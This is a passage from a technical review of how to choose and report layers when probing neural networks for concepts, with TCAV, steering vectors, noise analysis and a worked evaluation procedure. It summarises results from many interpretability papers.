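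The experiments covered 28 concepts and four networks: ResNet-50, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and the language model RoBERTa-base. The five datasets were celebrity faces, skin lesions, artificial shapes, ImageNet photographs and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Aslam and colleagues computed CAVs for each layer both with a support vector machine and with a method that amounts to a difference of means. The table shows the agreement with the penultimate layer, first for the difference of means and then for the support vector machine. The first four columns are for ResNet-50 and the last for RoBERTa.

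| Layers before the penultimate | Faces | Skin lesions | Shapes | ImageNet | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 / 0.913 | 1.000 / 0.762 | 0.955 / 0.833 | 1.000 / 0.950 | 1.000 / 0.558 |
| 2 | 1.000 / 0.944 | 0.998 / 0.735 | 0.906 / 0.646 | 0.662 / 0.932 | 1.000 / 0.697 |
| 3 | 1.000 / 0.962 | 0.989 / 0.756 | 0.804 / 0.619 | 0.631 / 0.795 | 1.000 / 0.440 |
| 4 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.903 / 0.678 | 0.783 / 0.567 | 0.352 / 0.540 | 1.000 / 0.490 |
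| 5 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.885 / 0.708 | 0.650 / 0.595 | 0.244 / 0.443 | 1.000 / 0.474 |

Aslam and colleagues describe the agreement as predominantly above 0.75 over the four layers before the penultimate one. Across all four networks, 42 of the 52 values are above 0.75 with the difference of means, and 29 are with the support vector machine.

Some of the high values follow from the mathematics. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, the only step between the last block and the penultimate layer is averaging over positions, which is affine. The difference of means must therefore give the same scores before and after this step if the examples are the same, and the measured agreement was 1.000 on three of the four image datasets in both networks. The support vector machine's agreement across this step in Inception v3 was only 0.420 for faces. The network cannot account for this drop, so it must come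 from how the classifier picks its direction, much as in the linear example.

The 1.000 for RoBERTa at all five layers is less impressive than it looks, for several reasons. Each CAV's score at the penultimate layer can only be 0 or 1, so perfect agreement means that the earlier scores were also all 0 or 1 and contain only a sign. There were only three text concepts (insulting, obscene and neutral), and the first two are close to the definition of the class the model had learned to detect. The examples of insults and obscenity came from Wikipedia comments, while the negative examples came from tweets. A direction that partly separates comments from tweets could stay the same for many layers without representing insults.

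The agreement expected by chance also depends on how many concepts score high. If half the scores at each layer are 1 and half are 0, unrelated layers have an average agreement of 0.5. If nine in ten are 1 at each layer and the rest are 0, the average is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, which is above the 0.75 mark. For skin lesions, Aslam and colleagues used the same collection of concept pictures as Nicolson and colleagues and also contrasted them with pictures that lacked the feature. High agreement there may therefore reflect the same mislabelled directions at every layer.

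Where the layers disagree, agreement does not always decline gradually with distance. In DenseNet-121, the agreement for faces under the difference of means was 0.200 at the nearest layer, 0.999 at the next and 0.529 two layers before that. An agreement of 0.2 means the scores differed by 0.8 on average, so most were nearly reversed.

Nicolson and colleagues reported variability that Aslam and colleagues attribute to the choice of classifier. That choice explains some of the variability, but the ImageNet results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. When CAVs were trained repeatedly for the ResNet-50, the difference of means gave more stable scores than the support vector machine (an average standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.134), but its scores agreed less between layers. Across all three image networks and five layers, the support vector machine's scores agreed better in 9 of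 15 cases. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means finds a worse direction on a dataset as complex as ImageNet, and they recommend the support vector machine for such data. The ImageNet test used only one concept, stripes, for a handful of animals, so it cannot show how general the exception is.

### Separating layer effects from sampling noise

Two layers can also differ by chance, because each new set of random examples gives a slightly different CAV. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They derived similar results for support vector machines and differences of means. The variance of each input's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate. Experiments with images, text, tables and vision-language models agreed with the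 theory.

The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off, however many random examples one adds. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can switch that sensitivity from positive to negative, so the input no longer counts toward the score.

Their figures for a BERT sentiment classifier give an idea of the size of the problem. The concepts were positive, negative and neutral adjectives, and the variance of the TCAV score closely followed

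$$\frac{0.295}{N}+0.0065 \text{ at layer 2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.329}{N}+0.0226 \text{ at layer 4.}$$

With 300 random examples, the variances are about 0.0075 and 0.0237. If a researcher computes one score at each layer, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0312}$, or about 0.18, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be noise. Averaging 30 independent runs at each layer would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03, making the same gap convincing.

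Noise of this kind cannot explain most of the contradictions that Nicolson and colleagues found. They trained 30 CAVs for each concept and layer and tested the average score against that of random CAVs at a strict 1% threshold. But all 30 CAVs used the same concept examples, so the test could not detect errors caused by an unlucky choice of examples.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the noise for a single input. They assume that its measured sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ (the true sensitivity) and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. The chance of a positive sign is then

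$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is 0, the chance is 0.5 for any $N$, so more data never settles the matter.

The formula also shows that noise alone can make a concept's score differ between layers. Suppose the true sensitivity is the same at two layers, but the CAV is four times as noisy at the second, so that $\sqrt N\mu/\sigma$ is 2 at the first and 0.5 at the second. Averaged over many CAVs, this input contributes 0.98 to the score at the first layer and 0.69 at the second. The concept would seem to matter less at the second layer, although only the estimate is worse.

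Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity. An input with sensitivity near zero counts as about a half, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the value rises towards 1. One choice of $\alpha$ turns the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming all sensitivities were equally likely beforehand. They estimate the noise separately for each input, which should make layers with different noise levels easier to compare. At the penultimate layer, every input still gets the same value, but it can now be anywhere between 0 and 1, which distinguishes a borderline direction from a certain one.

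Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed number of examples over several CAVs and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. Under their normal model, a smooth score from one CAV trained on all the examples can have the same expected value as the split version and no larger variance. This argument depends on the smooth score, so averaging over runs is still the better choice for ordinary TCAV scores.

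### Several peaks over depth

The studies so far compare a few layers at a time. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed concepts through every block of 35 language models from eight families. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence, each with 250 pairs of contrasting texts. At each layer, Henry measured how far apart the two groups' last-token activations were, relative to their spread:

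$$S(\ell)=\frac{\|\bar h_A-\bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\big)}}$$

Here $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the group means, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the variance of a group summed over all dimensions.

Henry found that this curve often has more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the separation for temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12, while sentiment had a single peak at layer 10. On average, a concept had 2.2 peaks per model. Picking only the best layer, as is usual, would miss all but the highest peak.

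The number of peaks depends heavily on how a peak is defined. Henry's method accepts any peak that stands out by at least 0.5% of the highest separation, then merges peaks with only a shallow valley between them. In GPT-2 XL, this gave ten peaks for the seven concepts, while a threshold of 10% gave seven, one for each concept. Deleting the concept direction at the two peaks for temporal order reduced the separation there by 46.5% and 77.5%, so at least some of the smaller peaks reflect directions along which the groups differ.

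A peak in separation isn't necessarily a peak in probe accuracy, as Henry acknowledges. The formula divides by the spread in all directions, including those that a linear probe can ignore. In the earlier two-neuron example, where two groups of points lay along parallel diagonals, halving the spread along the diagonals would double $S$, even though a support vector machine separates the groups perfectly either way.

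Some curves peaked within the first two blocks, mainly for concepts with strong word cues. Credibility was the clearest case. In GPT-2 XL, it had a weak early peak at layer 9 of 48 and its main peak at layer 45. These early peaks seem to give only limited support to the argument that word-level concepts are readable early, because Henry left out layer 0 and most of the peaks in the first two blocks were small.

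They may have been small because Henry read only the last token. In Gangloff's texts, an average over all tokens separated concepts far better in the early layers than the last token did.

Henry tested whether early peaks are lexical by comparing their directions with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both early and late peaks, no higher than expected for random vectors. This is evidence against the directions simply matching the word embeddings. However, a direction built entirely from word information could still have almost no similarity to those embeddings, because attention multiplies each word vector by a learned matrix before adding it to the last token.

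Henry also compared the directions at early and late peaks of the same concept. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, so the two peaks separate the same texts along rather different directions. Henry's data don't show whether these are two representations of the concept, one closer to its words and one closer to its meaning in context, or a single direction that gradually turns between the two peaks.

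These results come from the second version of the paper, which corrects or withdraws several claims from the first. The first version reported that concepts peak in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Repeating the analysis gave 0.05, which does not differ significantly from zero. The result depends on how a concept's main peak is chosen. Using a combined score that includes width gives 0.05, and taking the tallest peak gives 0.43. This paper's data did not clearly support any of the seven predictions Henry made in advance, so the curves are a better guide than the theory built on them.

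### Directions that keep turning

*Geometric Evolution Maps*, a companion paper by Henry (2026), examines how the direction changes around a peak. It covers all 493 combinations of 17 concepts and 29 language models. Henry divided each separation curve at its valleys and computed the difference of means at every layer. These models have a residual stream, so the directions from different layers have the same number of dimensions and one can measure the angle between them.

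The cosine similarity between the concept direction at the start of a region and at its end averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations. Estimation error cannot explain much of this change, because a noise check gave 0.970. The separation peak lies inside the region, so the direction is often still turning at the layer where the concept is easiest to separate by this measure. A CAV from that layer may therefore be a poor match for the layers just after it.

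Henry then asked whether the direction settles at the end of a region, and compared each region's last layer with the next layer. The average similarity was 0.906, but 45% of the regions end at the model's last layer, which has no next layer, so Henry's formula compares it with itself. Excluding those regions, the average was 0.828, and about half of the directions had a similarity above 0.85. The comparison spans only one layer step, so it cannot show whether a direction remains stable all the way to the output.

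Directions from just after a region did better than directions from the peak in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). The advantage seems to come from probing later in the network, whether or not the direction has stopped turning. In Henry's control experiment, the layers just after a region did better than other layers at a similar depth in only 53% of the combinations, which is about what chance would produce. The first version of the paper drew the opposite conclusion from a faulty control.

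A concept's direction may turn from layer to layer even if the concept itself stays the same. The blocks may shift many directions at once, as Gangloff's comparison with random groups of texts suggests. Henry's noise check rules out estimation error but not such a general shift. Testing whether a concept's direction turns differently from other directions would require comparing it, at each layer, with directions for random splits of the same texts.

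## How to choose and report a layer

A researcher may probe a layer to detect a concept in new inputs, explain a prediction, find where the concept forms in the network, or change the model's behaviour by adding a concept direction to its activations. The best layer can differ between these purposes even in the same network, which explains some of the conflicting advice.

### Explaining a prediction

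PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* is a tutorial for LIT, a Google tool for inspecting models. It generally recommends the layer closest to the prediction, which seems to contradict the case for early layers. Its example is a BERT model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The 28 sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress" serve as the concept. The TCAV score for the positive class is about 0.91, so mentions of acting push the model towards a positive label. Mentions of "music" have no significant effect.

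The advice is right for this purpose. BERT classifies a sentence from the vector of an extra token at its start, so anything that affects the label must have reached that vector by the last layer. Earlier in the network, information about acting may still be in the vector for "actor", and a gradient taken only at the extra token would miss its effect on the label. At layer 0, the extra token's vector is the same for every sentence, so it cannot yield a CAV.

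The last layer has drawbacks too. If each TCAV score there is either 0 or 1, as after the last block of a ResNet-50, 0.91 is only the share of CAVs that point towards the positive class. The last layer may also encode the concept only weakly, so one should check that a probe can still detect it. The tutorial's model provides activations only from this layer, so we can't tell from the example whether another layer would have given a different answer.

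Detecting mentions of acting is a different task, and an early layer suits it well. A probe on the average of the layer-0 vectors might catch related words that the search missed, such as "performance" or "cast", but it would not show whether the label depends on those words.

### Finding where a concept forms

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the one where the concept forms, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote. For example, if block 5 adds a vector to the stream whenever a text is toxic, and later blocks leave that direction alone, a probe can read toxicity at every layer from 5 onwards. If block 20 then removes unrelated variation, accuracy will peak at layer 20, even though the network computed toxicity at layer 5.

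In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained difference-of-means probes for four concepts at each layer of two small language models. They then chose the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most from the previous layer, provided that accuracy there was within a few percent of its peak. They call this the belief layer and argue that the model is building the concept there rather than just retaining it.

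| Concept | Layer in Gemma-2-2B | Layer in Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy in Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

The rule returns a layer even when the evidence for any layer is weak. An accuracy of 55.2% is barely better than guessing, so layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B is probably not where that model computes whether a statement is true. The score is also a dot product, so it can rise simply because a block makes all the activations longer.

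The steepest rise shows where the score grows fastest, which can be long after the concept first becomes readable. For toxicity in Gemma, Palit and colleagues traced which features contribute to the probe at layer 22 and found that two features in the very first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, so much of what the probe detects is lexical and available almost immediately.

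A more direct method is to probe what each block adds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on the update

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

instead of the stream itself, which removes much of the information that was already there. In the toxicity example, a probe on the updates would succeed at block 5 and fail at block 20. Success at a block still doesn't prove that the concept forms there, because a block can read a concept from the stream and write it again. The first block where such a probe succeeds is the best candidate.

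### Changing behaviour by adding a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Researchers often choose which layer to intervene on by probe accuracy, assuming that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also the best place to change it.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested reading and steering on 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as compassion and cruelty. For each pair, they had language models write 2,000 stories and took the difference between the two sides' mean activations. They steered three models at each layer in the middle third and had another model rate how strongly the answers expressed the concept. To find the best layer for reading, they measured how clearly single tokens revealed the concept.

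| Model | Blocks | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Layers with at least 90% of the best steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 19 | 16–24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 14 | 13–18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 24 | 22 | 20–27 |

The best layers for reading and steering differ by only one to four layers, and all lie between 44% and 64% of the models' depth. In each model, steering at the best reading layer instead of the best steering layer would lower the steering score by less than a tenth. Scherbakov and colleagues steered only in the middle third, so good layers may exist elsewhere, but each peak lies well inside the tested range.

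Scherbakov and colleagues also offer an explanation for why steering works best in the middle layers. A concept direction, like the residual stream, is the sum of what was there at layer 0 and what each block adds, so one can check which blocks strengthen it. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs in blocks 9 to 18 subtract from the direction that the concept has at the end of the network, and from block 19 they add to it. In all three models, this change of sign comes within one block of the best steering layer. A vector added much earlier passes through blocks that shrink it, while one added much later has fewer blocks left to amplify it. A formula based on this idea predicted the best layer to within one layer in all three models without any steering runs, but three models of similar size are a small sample.

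The best layer for reading also depends on how much text the probe is given. In Qwen3-8B, a probe given the first 64 tokens of a story reached an AUC of 0.95 at layers 18 to 27. With 128 tokens, it reached 0.95 at every layer from 1 to 36. The opposing stories use different words, and word statistics alone had a median AUC of 0.986, so with enough text the early layers are as adequate as the middle ones.

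In other models, the best layers for reading and steering are further apart. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. The best reading layer ranged from 29% of the depth to the last layer, while the best steering layer was between 48% and 74%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding a joy direction at the last layer, where reading was best, raised the measured joy of the answers by 0.02, the same as a random direction. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55.

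Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares steering at one layer with steering at four. Steering at layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though its confidence interval just included zero. Their reading test was also unusual because the probes were trained on sound or images and tested on text. The result is still a good reason not to steer at the last layer, where no later block can act on the change.

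A better guide than probe accuracy may be how well the training examples separate along the vector one plans to add. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, projected the examples onto the difference of means and computed

$$d'=\frac{|\text{mean}_+-\text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\text{var}_++\text{var}_-)}}$$

at each layer. This differs from asking whether any direction separates them. In the two-neuron example from the start, a support vector machine separates the groups perfectly, but $d'$ is only 1.2 because the groups overlap along the difference of means.

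Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including sycophancy, in three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the top three layers gave 97%, with 15 steering runs instead of 110. The search covered only layers 10 to 31, so it left out the early layers, where $d'$ might have been a poor guide. Each test set had only 50 questions. In Gemma-2-9B, trying the top three layers raised the hallucination score from 0.32 to only 0.76, compared with 0.96 at the best layer.

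Results from speech models are another reason not to rely on probe accuracy alone. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer was 0.004 in one setup and 0.64 in another. It seems best to use separation to pick a few middle layers and then test them by steering.

The direction also needs to be chosen separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions ranging from the plain difference of means to a classifier-like direction that corrects for the spread within each group. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. A good probe at the right layer can therefore still be a poor steering vector.

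### Detecting a concept

For detection, accuracy on new inputs is the right criterion. The module-by-module study by Odonnat and colleagues found that vision probes often do best inside the MLP. It also tested nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using more than 54,000 linear probes. These probes read activations averaged over all text tokens, at different depths and at eight places within each block.

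The best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The best place to probe was usually the output of the second normalization layer, a rescaled copy of the residual stream that feeds the MLP. Choosing a middle layer helped much more when the probe also used the right component. At 60% depth, probes on this rescaled copy beat probes on the last layer's residual stream by 2.4 percentage points on average. Probes on the residual stream itself at the same depth gained only about half a point, and in the smallest Llama model they lost 1.1 points.

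These figures come from 24 tasks in 31 languages that involve classifying whole texts, for example by topic or sentiment. They make 60% a sensible default for such tasks, but offer little guidance for detecting whether a sentence contains a certain kind of word. They are also averages. The recommended layer beat the last layer in 78% of the combinations of model and task, and did no better in the rest.

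### The luck in picking the best layer

The highest of many scores is partly luck, which is why the best places in Odonnat and colleagues' study give only an upper bound on the gain. Suppose that probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and that a researcher tests each on 200 items. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx0.028.$$

If all 32 layers have a true score of 0.80 and their measured scores have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.028, the largest error is on average 2.07 standard errors above zero. The best layer would then score about $0.80+2.07\times0.028\approx0.86$, and the researcher would report a peak at, say, layer 19, although no layer is better than any other. Trying two kinds of pooling at each layer doubles the number of candidates and raises the expected best score to about 0.87.

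The errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to fail on the same items. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r=0.75$, the expected best score is 0.83, still three points too high.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report its score on another:

$$\hat\ell=\arg\max_\ell A_\ell^{\text{validation}},\qquad \text{reported score}=A_{\hat\ell}^{\text{test}}$$

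Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared choosing a layer by its test score with choosing it on validation data, using models of brain-wave recordings. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the highest test score exceeded that of the layer chosen on validation data by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In nine combinations, the inner layer chosen by test score beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. Luck explains only part of the difference, since a small validation set can also lead researchers to choose a layer that really is worse.

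The bias can be much smaller in language models. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015, so picking the best of them could not raise the score much. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation, which suits small datasets. This method sets aside one part of the data, makes all choices on the rest, tests on the part set aside, and repeats this with each part in turn. The scores of two models changed by only 0.005 and 0.026, the second in the opposite direction from the usual bias. But the paper tested the choice of how many dimensions the probe used, so this is weak evidence about choosing layers.

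### A worked procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to detect two concepts in a 32-layer language model: a lexical one (the sentence mentions an animal) and a contextual one (the sentence is positive overall, taking negation into account).

1. **Write matched sentences.** For the animals, pair "The poodle lay by the door." with "The parcel lay by the door." For sentiment, write sets of four in which the soup is very good, not bad, very bad or not good. Each word then occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences.
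2. **Split the data by wording.** Put different animals in the training, validation and test sets, and likewise different objects. For sentiment, save new adjectives and new modifiers, such as "hardly" and "truly", for the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and leaves out entire types of scenario, so that a probe can't rely on familiar events.
3. **Probe every layer from 0 to 32.** Use the same kind of classifier throughout, once on the average of the token vectors and once on the last token.
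4. **Run two controls on the same split.** Train one classifier on word statistics, without the language model, and train the probes again on random labels.
5. **Fix the rule for choosing in advance.** Since an early layer takes less computation, a reasonable rule is to take the earliest layer whose validation AUC is within 0.02 of the best. Then use the test set once.

Some invented validation AUCs show how to apply the rule:

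| Layer | Animal, average | Animal, last token | Positive, average | Positive, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The rule selects the average at layer 0 for animals and, among the layers shown, the last token at layer 16 for sentiment. The last token is always a full stop, so probing only that token would have missed the animal concept at layer 0.

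Word statistics should score about 0.5 on both concepts. In the animal sentences, the names in the validation set don't appear in the training set, and word counts don't capture the similarity between a heron and a poodle. The 0.95 at layer 0 shows that the embedding table captures this similarity. If word statistics scored well here, other words, such as "barked", must be predicting the label. In the sentiment sentences, the words are balanced across labels, so only their combination predicts the label.

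A probe trained on random labels should also score about 0.5 at every layer. A higher score would mean that training data had leaked into the validation set. If the same words have to appear in both sets, shuffling the labels sentence by sentence is not enough to detect memorising. Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives each word one fixed random label, is the better check in that case, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still uses it.

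Researchers often can't balance the words in real texts, and then the word-statistics score helps show how lexical the task is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word statistics reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic texts and for prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. For sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. Bollepally and colleagues report such comparisons well. Besides the accuracy of the best layer and of word statistics, they give their emotion probe's accuracy at layer 0 (54.5%, almost exactly the word-statistics score) and with shuffled labels (10.6%).

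The report should plot probe performance across all layers for each pooling method, with the controls on the same axes. Reporting only the best layer hides whether performance peaks sharply or plateaus, and how well the probe already does at layer 0. *How Much is Left?* (2026), for instance, probed a model for the number of tokens it had yet to write. A probe on layer 0 had far higher error than a probe on all layers together, which showed that the current token alone did not contain the answer.

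If the direction itself matters, as in steering or TCAV, researchers should also report how stable it is. In Scherbakov and colleagues' experiments, eight stories per side were enough for a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions computed from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

The report should give the number of layers, the component within the block and the numbering convention. Sadeghi and Becker number the output of the first block 0, while Scherbakov and colleagues number the embeddings 0. Both studied Llama-3.1-8B, so layer 14 in the first study is the same as layer 15 in the second.
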